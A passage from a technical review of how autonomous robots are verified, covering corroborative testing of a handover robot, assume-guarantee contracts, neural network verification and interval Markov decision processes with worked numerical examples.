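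Some of the simulator's errors also partly cancel in the total. It missed pulls slightly too rarely (6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1) and lost track of the hand too often (4.2 per cent, compared with 3.1). The team acknowledge that the close match in the overall rate makes the simulator look more accurate than it is.

Most of the evidence for the success rate therefore still comes from the 100 physical handovers. With 88 successes in 100 handovers, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval extends from about 80 to 94 per cent. Estimating the rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 400,000 trials.

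That interval excludes the factory target of 95 per cent, so the robot appears to miss it. However, the calculation treats the handovers as independent, even though each person took part in ten. Individual scores ranged from six to ten, and two people accounted for seven of the twelve failures. The team found no significant effect of practice or of experience with robots, but a study of ten people could easily miss one. A rougher calculation, which counts each volunteer's score as one observation, gives a range of about 78 to 98 per cent, which includes the target. Both ranges are above the research target of 60 per cent.

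### A requirement that nobody tested

All the results describe practised, cooperative users. Eight of the ten volunteers had a background in robotics, and everyone trained until they had completed three handovers in a row. The team acknowledged this limit, calling it the "typical use case".

It matters most for a different requirement, that the robot must keep holding the leg if the person is not ready. The team checked this and several other requirements but did not resolve the differences. The table shows how often the robot satisfied four of these requirements.

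| Requirement | Physical trials | Tuned simulator | Formal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep hold if the person is not ready | never arose | 53 of 53 | always |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not modelled |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | never arose | not modelled |

None of the three methods tested the robot with an unready person, so the first row is less reassuring than it looks. The simulated person was always ready, and the 53 cases arose only because a sensor failed to detect this. The formal model also assumed that the person was always ready. It further assumed that no sensor ever reports an unready person as ready, because the volunteers had provided no data on that error. All three methods share the assumption that the person is ready, so their agreement cannot show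 whether it is true.

The same problem affects a fallback that Webster and colleagues suggest for when full agreement is impossible. If three methods put a system's reliability at 92, 98 and 93 per cent, they say, all three support the claim that it is at least 92 per cent. This holds only if the lowest figure is not an overestimate, and leaving out distracted users could make all three figures overestimates.

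The second row shows that the physical trials and the simulator's check defined "ready" differently. In the trials, it meant that the person was ready. In the simulator's check, it meant that all three sensors had given a positive reading, so a missed pull never counted as a failure.

The third row comes closest to an independent comparison, because the team had not tuned the simulator to match it. The real robot broke the speed rule in 20 of 98 tests, or about 20 per cent. (The paper's text gives the figure as 78, which is the number of passes in its table.) The simulated robot broke it in 63 of 500, or about 13 per cent. The team regard these results as consistent, and both reveal the fault. But the gap is nearly eight percentage points, slightly more than chance would usually produce. The gap was only 0.2 points for the success rate, which the team had tuned the simulator to match.

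Using three methods helped because the disagreements between them exposed problems. Some of these, such as the repeated sensor readings and the check that ignored dropped legs, were mistakes in the verification itself. An engineer who ran only the volunteer trials would not have made them, and would have reached the 88 per cent figure with far less work. The possible crash, however, concerns the robot's own software, and the physical trials did not show it. The corrected models may also be useful for studying new situations, though their accuracy there is still unknown.

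### What would be a fair test?

The team could have frozen both models, recorded their predictions, and then recruited new volunteers. A hundred new handovers would easily have been enough to show that the early formal model's prediction of almost 100 per cent was wrong, but too few to reliably distinguish 88 per cent from 92.

Predicting the effect of a change to the robot or its users would be a harder test of the models. For example, Webster and colleagues recommend making the sensing more robust to sudden movements. The models could predict how many failures this would prevent, and the team could then make the change and count the failures that remain. The models could also predict what happens when a user looks away halfway through the task.

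AI agents do something similar in *RoboBuilder* (2026), where they redesign robots that have failed to cross real obstacles. An agent studies video of the failure and corrects the simulator until the old design fails there as it did in reality. To discourage corrections that fit only one case, the agent may change at most two parameters and add one, and may not add anything specific to the course or the design. The agent then redesigns the robot in the corrected simulator, and the new version is tested on the real obstacle. In three of the sessions, two redesigns got across and one did not. These are few cases, but the real trial came after the correction and could have contradicted it.

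### Later applications

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, applied corroborative verification to five robots that fetch items in a cloakroom. One rule barred the robots from a zone in front of the fire exit. The team did 1,000 runs in a simple simulator, 10 in a more realistic one and 5 with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also built formal models from the simulation data.

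All three methods agreed that the robots broke the rule. This is weak corroboration because the robots wandered at random and could not recognise the exit, so almost any model would have shown them entering the zone. The times they spent in the zone and in a surrounding buffer zone are more informative.

| Average time per run | Realistic simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in front of the exit | 46 s | 73 s |
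| More than one robot in the buffer zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer zone | 31 s | 80 s |

Abeywickrama and colleagues had expected differences, and suggest that these might shrink over many more runs, which would be too expensive to carry out physically. The formal models can't settle the matter because the team built them from the simulators' output, so any errors in the simulators carry over.

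*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project in which engineers combined proofs, runtime monitors, simulation and a physical testbed to check 20 requirements for a robot arm that grasps space debris. The limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. The same report includes BERT 2 as a case study and lists scaling the approach beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem. Even for a single handover with a person who could do almost nothing wrong, BERT 2's formal model took about 300 lines of code.

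### Using a simulator without trusting it

Statisticians have a way to combine real and simulated results that does not require them to agree. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to a robot arm that picks up objects. They ran a small number of situations both in reality and in simulation, and many more in simulation alone. The estimate of real performance is then

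average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials

As an invented example, suppose a robot succeeds in 45 of 60 real trials, while the simulator predicts 51 successes in the same 60 situations. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. If it predicts an 83 per cent success rate over 700 further situations, subtracting this error gives a corrected estimate of 73 per cent.

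The method also produces a confidence interval, which narrows only if the simulator is good at predicting which real trials go well. In one experiment with 60 paired trials, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. The average width of the 90 per cent interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the team estimated that this saved over a quarter of the hardware trials. In another experiment the correlation was about zero and simulation saved no trials, which seems right because an uninformative simulator should not increase confidence.

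The guarantee assumes that the paired and additional situations come from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this, because they had about 120 real objects and took the additional ones from an online library of 3D models. The correction also needs paired trials that nobody has used to tune the simulator. If the Bristol team had measured their simulator's bias on the 100 handovers they used to tune it, they would have found almost none, because the tuning had already removed it for those handovers.

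The reduction in real trials can be much larger when the simulator is better. In *Sim2Val* (2025), a study of automated driving, real and simulated measurements had correlations above 0.9. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 paired episodes and 781 simulated ones gave an interval as narrow as 807 real episodes would have. *Sim2Val* used a related method called control variates. Badithela and colleagues warn that intervals from this method can miss the true value more often than they should when there are few real trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the first method, with its stricter intervals, to robots that handle objects.

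These methods estimate a robot's average success rate across a set of situations. They do not help with situations outside that set, and they cannot incorporate a proof, because a proof has no score to put into the formula.

It is harder to put a number on the confidence gained from different kinds of evidence. Suppose a proof and a test campaign each have a one-in-ten chance of passing a faulty robot. If their errors are independent, both will pass it one time in a hundred. If both ignore distracted users and the fault appears only with such users, the second check adds nothing. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) compares the hope that two arguments will justify more confidence than one to the hope that two versions of a program will be more reliable than one.

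*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) treats tests and formal verification as alternative arguments that each raise confidence independently. Webster and colleagues place their own results in this category, which fits their first formal model and simulator better than the tuned ones. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) accumulates independent evidence and averages dependent evidence. If averaged, the two tuned models would add little to the volunteers' results. The answer therefore depends largely on someone's judgement of how dependent the evidence is.

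### VERITAS

*IDDMBSE* (Baras, Damera and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of engineering tools that includes VERITAS, which combines proofs, experiments and monitoring. The first VERITAS module translates design diagrams into formal models and checks them. The second runs many simulations to estimate failure rates where a formal model would be too complex. The third creates runtime monitors that watch the finished robot and raise an alarm if it breaks a specification. A design counts as assured only if it passes all three. The modules share one set of requirements, which should reduce the kind of confusion seen at Bristol over the word "ready", though a mistake in those requirements would affect every module.

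In the main published demonstration, three ground robots had to reach their goals while avoiding forbidden areas. An optimiser planned routes that, according to its model, would satisfy each robot's specification. VERITAS then scored the paths the robots actually followed, with negative scores again marking failures. The scores were 0.199, −0.04 and 0.999, so the second robot narrowly failed despite its plan. The failure may be due to the optimiser's simplified, linear model of how the robots move, but Baras and colleagues do not trace the cause.

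Like BERT 2's dropped legs, this result is useful because checking what happened exposed an error that the planning model could not show. But it comes from three paths in a simulated test range. The team have also published methods for generating formal models and monitors from robots' task plans. They have not yet shown an example in which one requirement goes through all three modules and the results are compared with each other and checked against new physical trials.

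## How can parts verified by different methods support a claim about the whole system?

Corroborative verification applies several methods to the same behaviour. More often, engineers divide a system into parts and verify each with the method that suits it, because a model checker that works well on a planner is of little use on a camera. For a car, they may end up with a proof about the planner, test results for the camera software and the manufacturer's figures for the brakes, each of which covers only one part of the car.

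### Contracts

To connect results from different verification methods, engineers write a contract for each part, with an assumption about what the part receives and a guarantee about what it then delivers. Suppose one part has assumption A₁ and guarantee G₁, and passes its output to another part with assumption A₂ and guarantee G₂. If both parts satisfy their contracts and G₁ implies A₂, then G₂ holds whenever A₁ holds.

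The condition that G₁ must imply A₂ is easy to overlook. Suppose a supplier shows that a sensor measures distances to within 2 metres, and the planner's developers prove that the planner is safe if distances are right to within 1 metre. Both results are correct, but together they don't establish that the car is safe, because the sensor's error may exceed the 1 metre that the planner's proof assumes.

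Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, give the rule in logical form for robots built with the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. Each node's contract has the form

A(i) ⇒ ◇G(o)

where i is the node's input, o is its output and ◇ means "eventually". Further rules cover nodes that feed several others, nodes that combine several inputs, and loops.

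The rules largely leave out timing. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that brakes only after hitting someone still satisfies its contract. The rule for combining inputs also assumes that outputs persist once a node has produced them. That is reasonable for a map, but a car moving at 8 metres per second travels 4 metres in half a second, so an old report of a pedestrian's position may be very inaccurate. Luckcuck and colleagues leave tighter timing to later work.

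Combining contracts also requires that they do not depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the camera software detects pedestrians if the car stays below 8 metres per second, and the speed controller keeps the car below that speed if the camera software detects pedestrians. A car that speeds past people without detecting them violates neither contract. Engineers can often break such a circle by reasoning forward in time. The car starts at rest, and they show that each part keeps its guarantee for the next instant if the other has kept its own so far.

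### Stopping for a pedestrian

With some invented figures, contracts can cover the rule from Leahy and colleagues that a car should stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian. Let the car travel at 8 metres per second (about 18 mph), take 0.5 seconds to detect the pedestrian and decide to brake, and then slow down at 4 metres per second squared. It covers

8 × 0.5 = 4 m before braking, and 8² / (2 × 4) = 8 m while braking

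which makes 12 metres. Ten feet adds about 3 metres. If the reported position can be wrong by 1 metre, a pedestrian who appears to be 16 metres away may really be only 15 metres away, so the planner has to react at a reported 16 metres. Detection must therefore work at about that range.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Daylight and a clear view | Within 0.3 s, reports any pedestrian up to about 16 m away, with the distance right to within 1 m |
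| Planner | Such a report, and a speed of at most 8 m/s | Orders full braking within 0.2 s |
| Brakes | Dry road and a speed of at most 8 m/s | Slow the car at 4 m/s² or more |

The contracts make it easier to see how a change to one part affects the others. If the road is wet and the brakes can slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 20 metres to stop, and detection has to work at 24 metres. The engineers can look for better cameras, or they can limit the speed to 6 metres per second, at which the car again stops in 12 metres. On a dry road at the original speed, cutting processing time by a tenth of a second reduces the required detection range by 0.8 metres.

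However, the calculation also assumes that the pedestrian stands still, and this assumption is not in any of the three contracts. The car takes 2.5 seconds to stop. In that time, someone walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 3.5 metres, which is more than the safety margin. Even perfect verification of each part against its contract would not reveal this problem.

### Adding up the chances of failure

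No camera system detects everyone, so a realistic guarantee has to allow for failures. Suppose perception breaks its guarantee in at most 1 per cent of encounters with pedestrians and the brakes break theirs in at most 0.1 per cent, while the planner always keeps its own. The car can fail only if at least one of the two parts fails, so

P(car fails) ≤ P(perception fails) + P(brakes fail) ≤ 1% + 0.1% = 1.1%

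The chance that at least one part fails is at most the sum of the two failure rates, whether or not the failures are independent, because any overlap only lowers it. If the rates are exactly 1 per cent for perception and 0.1 per cent for the brakes, that chance is 1.099 per cent when the failures are independent and 1 per cent when every brake failure coincides with a perception failure. Not knowing how the failures are related therefore makes very little difference here.

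Dropping the assumption of independence loosens the bound much more when one part is a backup for another and the system fails only if both do. With the same two failure rates, independence would give a system failure chance of 0.001 per cent, but without it the best available bound is 0.1 per cent, a hundred times higher.

The two rates also have to use the same unit, such as images or encounters. A network that misses pedestrians in 1 per cent of images may miss them in a higher or lower percentage of encounters, because misses often occur in consecutive images. The car in this example would travel 8 metres during a one-second lapse like the one in Fremont and colleagues' track tests.

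The 1.1 per cent also applies only while the assumptions hold. If the road is wet in 5 per cent of encounters and nobody has analysed wet roads, the bound rises to 6.1 per cent. If the rates come from tests, they are uncertain too. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 encounters without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. Each conclusion then has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both are right may be only 90 per cent.

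A failure rate of 1.1 per cent would be far too high for a real car, which might meet a hundred pedestrians in a day. To reach one failure per million encounters, the engineers would have to divide that allowance among the parts. The learned perception component would probably be the hardest to test against its share.

### Pixels, beliefs and forces

The contracts in the pedestrian example all use metres and seconds, but the tools that verify the parts usually do not, a mismatch called the semantic gap. A camera image consists of pixels, a planner's rules may refer to beliefs such as "there is a pedestrian ahead", and a model of the brakes uses forces.

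In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (2020), Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues added a program, called an agent, to a simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover. The agent decides where the rover goes without waiting for instructions from Earth. The rover patrols three waypoints. It should skip any with high radiation and should not open its arm or mast in strong wind. The team verified each part with a different tool.

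| Part | Tool | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | AJPF, a model checker for agent programs | After ordering a move to waypoint A, the agent eventually believes that it is at A |
| Agent's interface with its surroundings | Dafny, a program verifier | The agent orders no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages to wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Each order eventually gets a result |
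| Readings during a run | ROSMonitoring, which generates runtime monitors | Conditions count as "fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5 |

If the wheels slip, the first property can hold even though the rover is somewhere else. The team did not link the four sets of results, leaving that for future work.

A year earlier, *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues, 2019) had sketched a way to do this with contracts in first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Its example was also a planetary rover. In a two-line contract, the agent guarantees that it picks a plan shorter than every other available plan. The contract contains a mistake, because no choice can satisfy this guarantee if two plans tie for shortest.

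They also proposed measuring confidence by the share of possible pairings of a part with a kind of method that were usable. With four parts and three kinds of method, nine of the twelve pairings were usable, which gave 75 per cent. This seems a poor guide, because it ignores what the methods found. Vision was checked only by testing, and a rover that does not detect rocks is at risk however thoroughly engineers have checked its planner.

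### A rover in a nuclear store

Luckcuck and colleagues later worked out the contracts in full for a simulated rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. They verified its localisation by reading the code, its navigation by running 47 simulated trips, its agent with AJPF and its radiation sensor with a handwritten proof. They acknowledge that the link between each contract and its verification is informal. The contract specifies what to check, and engineers have to translate it into the terms of their chosen method.

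A requirement can lose some of its meaning when it is translated for a particular verification tool. AJPF does not handle decimal coordinates well, so "the robot is at (x, y)" became "the agent believes it was going to waypoint 4 and that the move succeeded". The action "inspect" did not name a waypoint, so an agent that skipped waypoint 4 and inspected waypoint 5 would still satisfy the rule that it must eventually inspect waypoint 4. The team therefore added a check on the agent's record of which waypoints it had inspected.

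In the navigation contract, the robot has arrived when its position is (x, y). In the simulated trips it stopped 21.4 centimetres away on average. The team had set a tolerance of 25 centimetres in each direction and concluded that navigation met its contract. But the worst trip ended 43 centimetres away, and even an error of 25 centimetres in both directions at once comes to only about 35. At least one trip therefore broke the contract. (The reported standard deviation of 4 millimetres cannot be right either. With results ranging from 8 to 43 centimetres, it must be at least 3.7 centimetres.)

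This failure did not affect the claim about the whole system, which is a weakness of the claim. The agent's only assumption was that the radiation status would be red, orange or green. The radiation sensor can report nothing else, so the earlier guarantees trivially implied this assumption. The resulting claim is that the agent eventually gives the right orders for the information it receives, which would remain true even if navigation reported the wrong position every time. If the agent's contract had assumed a position correct to within 25 centimetres, the 43-centimetre trip would have violated that assumption, and the claim about the whole system would no longer have followed.

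The agent's contract also differs from the original requirements, under which the robot must inspect every waypoint unless the radiation is high (red). Under the contract, the robot returns to the entrance at orange as well. This may be a sensible precaution, but it means that proving the agent satisfies its contract does not prove that it meets the original requirement.

Luckcuck and colleagues combine the contracts of individual parts to derive what the parts jointly guarantee, which may not be what the system is required to do. They tried this method on the design of another rover, which must never run out of battery. An earlier project had started from that requirement and checked that the parts' contracts implied it. Working up from the contracts, Luckcuck and colleagues could show only that the rover recharges fully when it needs to.

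Contracts let engineers replace a part without verifying everything again. The new part must not assume more than the old one and must guarantee at least as much. To demonstrate this, the team wrote a second version of the agent in Dafny. This version gives orders only if the wheels are ready, a condition that is not in the original contract. The addition is reasonable, but strictly, the rest of the argument now needs the assumption that the wheels will be ready.

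The team also looked at 56 published verification studies and judged that its approach would suit 20. Another 20 concerned swarms and other distributed systems with an unspecified number of similar members, which the rules cannot yet handle.

### Grasping space debris

Both rovers existed only in simulation, but the debris-grasping study also used real hardware. In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022) verified software for a spacecraft that grips a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pulls it closer. The software was almost finished when they began. They first described the system in AADL, a language for modelling hardware and software architecture. This led them to split one program into two, one to clean up the camera's depth image and one to choose where to grip.

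They then wrote 20 requirements in FRET, a NASA tool that turns restricted English into temporal logic. Dafny proofs covered five of these, all concerning the two programs. Monitors generated with ROSMonitoring covered eight, including one also covered by Dafny. The team met some others through the experimental setup. For example, the target had to be motionless before contact, so they did not move it.

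A requirement can pass a formal check and still miss its purpose. The program that chooses the grip had to generate "several" candidates, but the formal version only requires a list of length at least zero, which an empty list satisfies. The same program also assumes that the cleaned-up image contains at least one point. In the Dafny model, the filter returns the original image if filtering would remove every point. The filter's guarantee therefore implies the grip program's assumption, but neither specifies whether the points belong to the nozzle or to the background.

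The system met the monitored requirements in simulation. The team then used a test rig in which one robot arm acted as the spacecraft's arm and another moved the target as if it were weightless. Two monitors reported violations on the rig.

| Requirement | What happened on the test rig | Revised requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the target 0.3 to 0.5 m | The arm's safety mode stopped it sooner | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
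| Grip with a force of 180 N | This was the gripper's maximum, and it did not always reach it | 100 to 180 N |

(The paper's discussion gives the distances in centimetres, but its list of requirements has metres.)

In both cases the fault lay in the requirement, which exceeded what the hardware could do. The simulated arm and gripper had no such limits. Changing the requirement was reasonable, but lowering the guaranteed force weakens one part's contract, and anything that relied on 180 newtons needs checking again. In a separate trial, the team deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons. This was too little, as the target slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for both requirements detected the problem. The team chose the lower limit of 100 newtons through experiments, but a different piece of debris might need more.

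*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which looks back on several such projects, presents the monitors as a bridge between the models and reality. In these experiments, the monitors read log files after each run, so they could detect a violation but not prevent it.

### What neural network verifiers prove

Engineers can inspect the rules of an agent like the rover's, but camera software usually contains a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training. In *Towards Compositional Verification for Modular Robotic Systems* (2020), Cardoso, Dennis and colleagues left a rover's obstacle detection to testing because it might include a learned component, which they said could not be formally verified. That claim is too sweeping, because tools can prove some properties of neural networks, though usually not the ones the rover needs.

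The usual property is robustness to small changes. Take a photograph x₀ that the network correctly labels "pedestrian", and consider every image x in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount ε. The verifier tries to prove that

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the score for "pedestrian" is higher than the score for any other label.

There are far too many such images to test one by one, so the verifier calculates bounds on the scores instead. For example, a toy network might take a single input x between −1 and 1 and output ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each term is at most 1, so its first bound on the sum is 2, which is too high to prove this. It then splits the range at 0. In each half, one of the terms is always 0, so the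 output is at most 1, which completes the proof. A network with n ReLU units may need up to 2ⁿ cases, which is why large networks are difficult to verify.

Developers of neural network verification tools compare them in an annual competition. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. This tool combines calculated bounds with splitting the problem into smaller cases. It also won in 2025, when only seven tools finished (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

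They also face another kind of semantic gap, because many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the computer that runs the network rounds numbers. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a property only within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool's proof and another tool's counterexample could both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it breaks the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues admit that the verdict in borderline cases may still depend on that environment.

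### Why "this is a pedestrian" is hard to specify

A robustness proof starts from an image that a person has labelled and covers only images very close to it. The same pedestrian a metre to the left, or in a raincoat, is usually far outside that range, because many pixels change by much more than ε. Luckcuck describes a key correctness property as whether a network could give different labels to two inputs that look identical to a person. Even this property goes further than the usual proof, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes no visible difference but can greatly change pixel values along sharp edges.

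The contract in the pedestrian example instead requires the software to report a pedestrian whenever the image shows one within about 16 metres. Nobody knows how to write "the image shows a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. Such a formula would itself be a perfect detector, so the network would be unnecessary.

Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. One of the competition's benchmarks, ACAS Xu, uses small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Their inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can state which advice is unacceptable in which situation, and a verifier can check a range of situations at once.

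### Perception contracts

A perception contract limits the error in the perception software's output, so nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a form of assume-guarantee reasoning. Engineers work backwards from the behaviour of the whole system to calculate how far the estimated state can be from the true state before the system might break its requirement. They then prove that the system is safe for every estimate within that limit, and test whether the perception software stays within it.

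In the pedestrian example, the limit is 1 metre when the pedestrian is about 16 metres away, but it can be looser at other distances. At 30 metres, the estimate can be almost 14 metres too short before the car brakes unnecessarily, and an estimate that is too long does no harm while the pedestrian is still that far away. Engineers can test the software by comparing its reports with the measured positions of real people. The contract also has to count a missed pedestrian as a violation, since there is no estimated position to compare.

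This gives the planner and the brakes a precise assumption to rely on. The evidence that perception meets this assumption is still statistical and comes from the conditions the engineers tested. Peper and colleagues point out that vision software is fragile when those conditions change, and that earlier work on perception contracts offered no guarantee once the images differed from those used to build the model. Their method uses interval models to estimate whether the assumption still holds in a new environment.

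### Plans from language models

Some robots get their plans from a language model, which turns an instruction into a list of steps. Contracts can still be useful here because a separate program can check each plan before the robot carries it out. It might check that every step stays on the map and avoids known obstacles. The engineers then need to verify only the checker, the parts that execute the plan, and what the robot does when the checker rejects a plan.

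A vision-language-action model is harder to fit into this scheme. It turns images and an instruction directly into movements, so it may produce no separate plan to check and no estimate of a pedestrian's position to compare with the actual one. Engineers can still put a contract around the whole model, for example by limiting the robot's speed and force, but they cannot easily divide the claim about the model's behaviour into smaller claims.

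## How can verification allow for probabilities that are not known exactly?

The failure rates in a contract and the probabilities in an MDP usually come from a limited number of trials. BERT 2, for example, dropped the table leg in 3 of 100 attempts to pick it up and carry it. Suppose a similar robot has to complete ten carries in a row. If its true drop rate is 3 per cent, its chance of success is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. But the 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 drops in 100 runs from 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. The chance of success is 94 per cent at the lower drop rate and only 41 per cent at the higher one.

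A model checker given the single figure 0.03 will return 74 per cent, without indicating that the answer could be 41 per cent. The uncertainty grows in longer tasks. If the success rate per step is between 98 and 99 per cent, the success rate over 50 steps is between 36 and 61 per cent.

### A game against nature

An interval MDP has the same states and actions as an ordinary MDP, but each transition has a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. It is the simplest common kind of robust MDP, a model with a set of permitted probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a game in which the robot chooses an action, and then an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the permitted probabilities that are worst for the robot. A policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time against this opponent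 succeeds at least that often under any probabilities within the ranges.

Let V(s) be the best probability of success that the robot can guarantee from state s. It is 1 in the goal states and 0 in states from which the robot can no longer succeed. Everywhere else it satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted probability distributions over the next state s′. An ordinary MDP has the same equation without the "min", because its 𝒫(s, a) contains only one distribution.

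Suppose an action can lead to three states, A, B and C, with values 1, 0.6 and 0. Nature first gives each state the lower bound on its probability. These bounds add up to 0.67, and nature distributes the remaining 0.33 starting with the lowest-valued state. C can take another 0.18 before it reaches its upper bound, and the other 0.15 goes to B.

| Next state | Value | Permitted range | Worst case | Best case |
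|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6–0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05–0.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| C | 0 | 0.02–0.2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The worst-case value of the action is 0.60 × 1 + 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.72. Assigning as much probability as possible to the best states first gives the best-case value, 0.948. This greedy method works because moving probability from a better state to a worse one always lowers the action's value.

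A model checker repeats this step for every state and action until the values settle. For example, the corridor robot might make 750 slow attempts and end at the dock 375 times, at the foot of the stairs 15 times and still in the corridor 360 times, the same proportions as in the original table. The 95 per cent intervals are then 0.464 to 0.536 for docking, 0.011 to 0.033 for falling and 0.444 to 0.516 for staying. Starting from 0 for the corridor, the first three rounds of the worst-case calculation give 0.464, 0.697 and 0.815, and the value settles at 0.464/0.497, or about 0.934. The best case is about 0.980. The robot is required to succeed with probability at least 0.95, which lies between these two values, so 750 attempts are still too few to establish whether it does.

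Ranges can also change which action is best. Suppose the robot could use a ramp instead, and has done so successfully in all of its 20 attempts. The estimated chance of success on the ramp is 100 per cent, but the lower end of the interval is 83 per cent, so under a robust policy the robot still takes the slow corridor. That is sensible for a robot at work, but a robot that always followed this policy would never find out whether the ramp was better. Suilen and colleagues note that researchers instead assume the most favourable probabilities in the range when they want a learning system to explore efficiently.

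### Linked choices

The greedy step treats each action in each state separately. This is correct if the probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for another, a property called rectangularity. Many real uncertainties lack it. Suppose a drone flies to a mast and back in a steady wind of unknown direction. It completes the outward leg with probability 0.9 + w and the return leg with probability 0.9 − w, where w lies between −0.08 and 0.08. An interval model gives each leg a range of 0.82 to 0.98, so its worst case for the round trip is 0.82 × 0.82, or about 67 per cent. But a steady wind cannot be against the drone in both directions, so the true worst case is 0.98 × 0.82, or about 80 per cent.

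Ignoring the link is therefore safe but pessimistic, here by 13 percentage points. The calculation is much harder when the link is kept. The table gives results that Suilen and colleagues report for finding a policy's worst-case value when later rewards count for less. The results apply when the permitted set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted.

| Which of nature's choices are linked | What the best policy may need | Computing time |
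|---|---|---|
| None | One fixed action per state | Polynomial |
| Those for different actions in the same state | Random choices | Polynomial |
| Those in different states | Random choices and a memory of the past | NP-hard |

For NP-hard problems, every known algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case. Memory helps in the last row because the past contains information. For example, a drone's difficulty flying out is evidence about the wind.

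Choosing actions at random can help a robot when one unknown probability affects two actions in opposite ways. In an example from Suilen and colleagues, this probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and a high value is bad for one action and good for the other. If the worst-case value can depend on which action the robot takes, the robot can guarantee an expected reward of only 55. If the value must be the same whichever action it takes, the robot can guarantee 75 by picking at random.

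Modellers also have to decide whether the unknown probabilities can change over time. Under static uncertainty, they are fixed, so nature has to repeat its choice whenever the robot takes the same action in the same state. Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can choose again each time. A worn gripper is closer to the static case and gusty wind to the dynamic one. In a rectangular model, the worst-case value is the same under both assumptions, even though dynamic uncertainty gives nature more freedom, provided both the robot and nature choose according to the current state alone. In the corridor, for instance, varying the risk of a fall doesn't make the worst case any worse, because the highest permitted risk is always the worst. The two assumptions can give different answers if the robot cannot observe its own state exactly, which is normal for robots with imperfect sensors. Suilen and colleagues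 warn that many papers leave such assumptions unstated.

### Learning the ranges from data

The standard way to get the ranges is to count how often each action led to each next state and compute a confidence interval for each proportion. If nobody has tried an action in some state, the range is 0 to 1.

The guarantee depends on every interval containing the true probability. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transition probabilities, about 50 of the 95 per cent intervals would miss the true value on average. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the usual correction, which divides the permitted chance of error equally among the transitions. For 95 per cent confidence that all 1,000 intervals are correct, each may have a probability of error of only 0.00005.

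This correction widens the interval for 3 drops in 100 from 0.6–8.5 per cent to about 0.05–16 per cent. The guaranteed chance of ten carries without a drop then falls from 41 to about 17 per cent. It takes only about four times as many trials to bring the intervals back to roughly their original width, even with a thousandfold correction.

Engineers can reduce the number of intervals if they know that several transitions have the same probability. Suppose a robot uses one gripper at ten workstations and drops 3 of 100 objects at each. If the drop rate is the same everywhere, the engineers can pool the data. The interval for 30 drops in 1,000 is about 2.0 to 4.3 per cent, so the probability of ten carries without a drop is at least about 65 per cent. But if an awkward shelf makes drops more likely at one workstation, pooling would hide the difference.

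Bayesian updating starts from a prior range and narrows it as data come in. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the prior range a strength, which is the number of trials it is supposed to be worth. After k events in N trials, a prior range from a to b with strength n becomes

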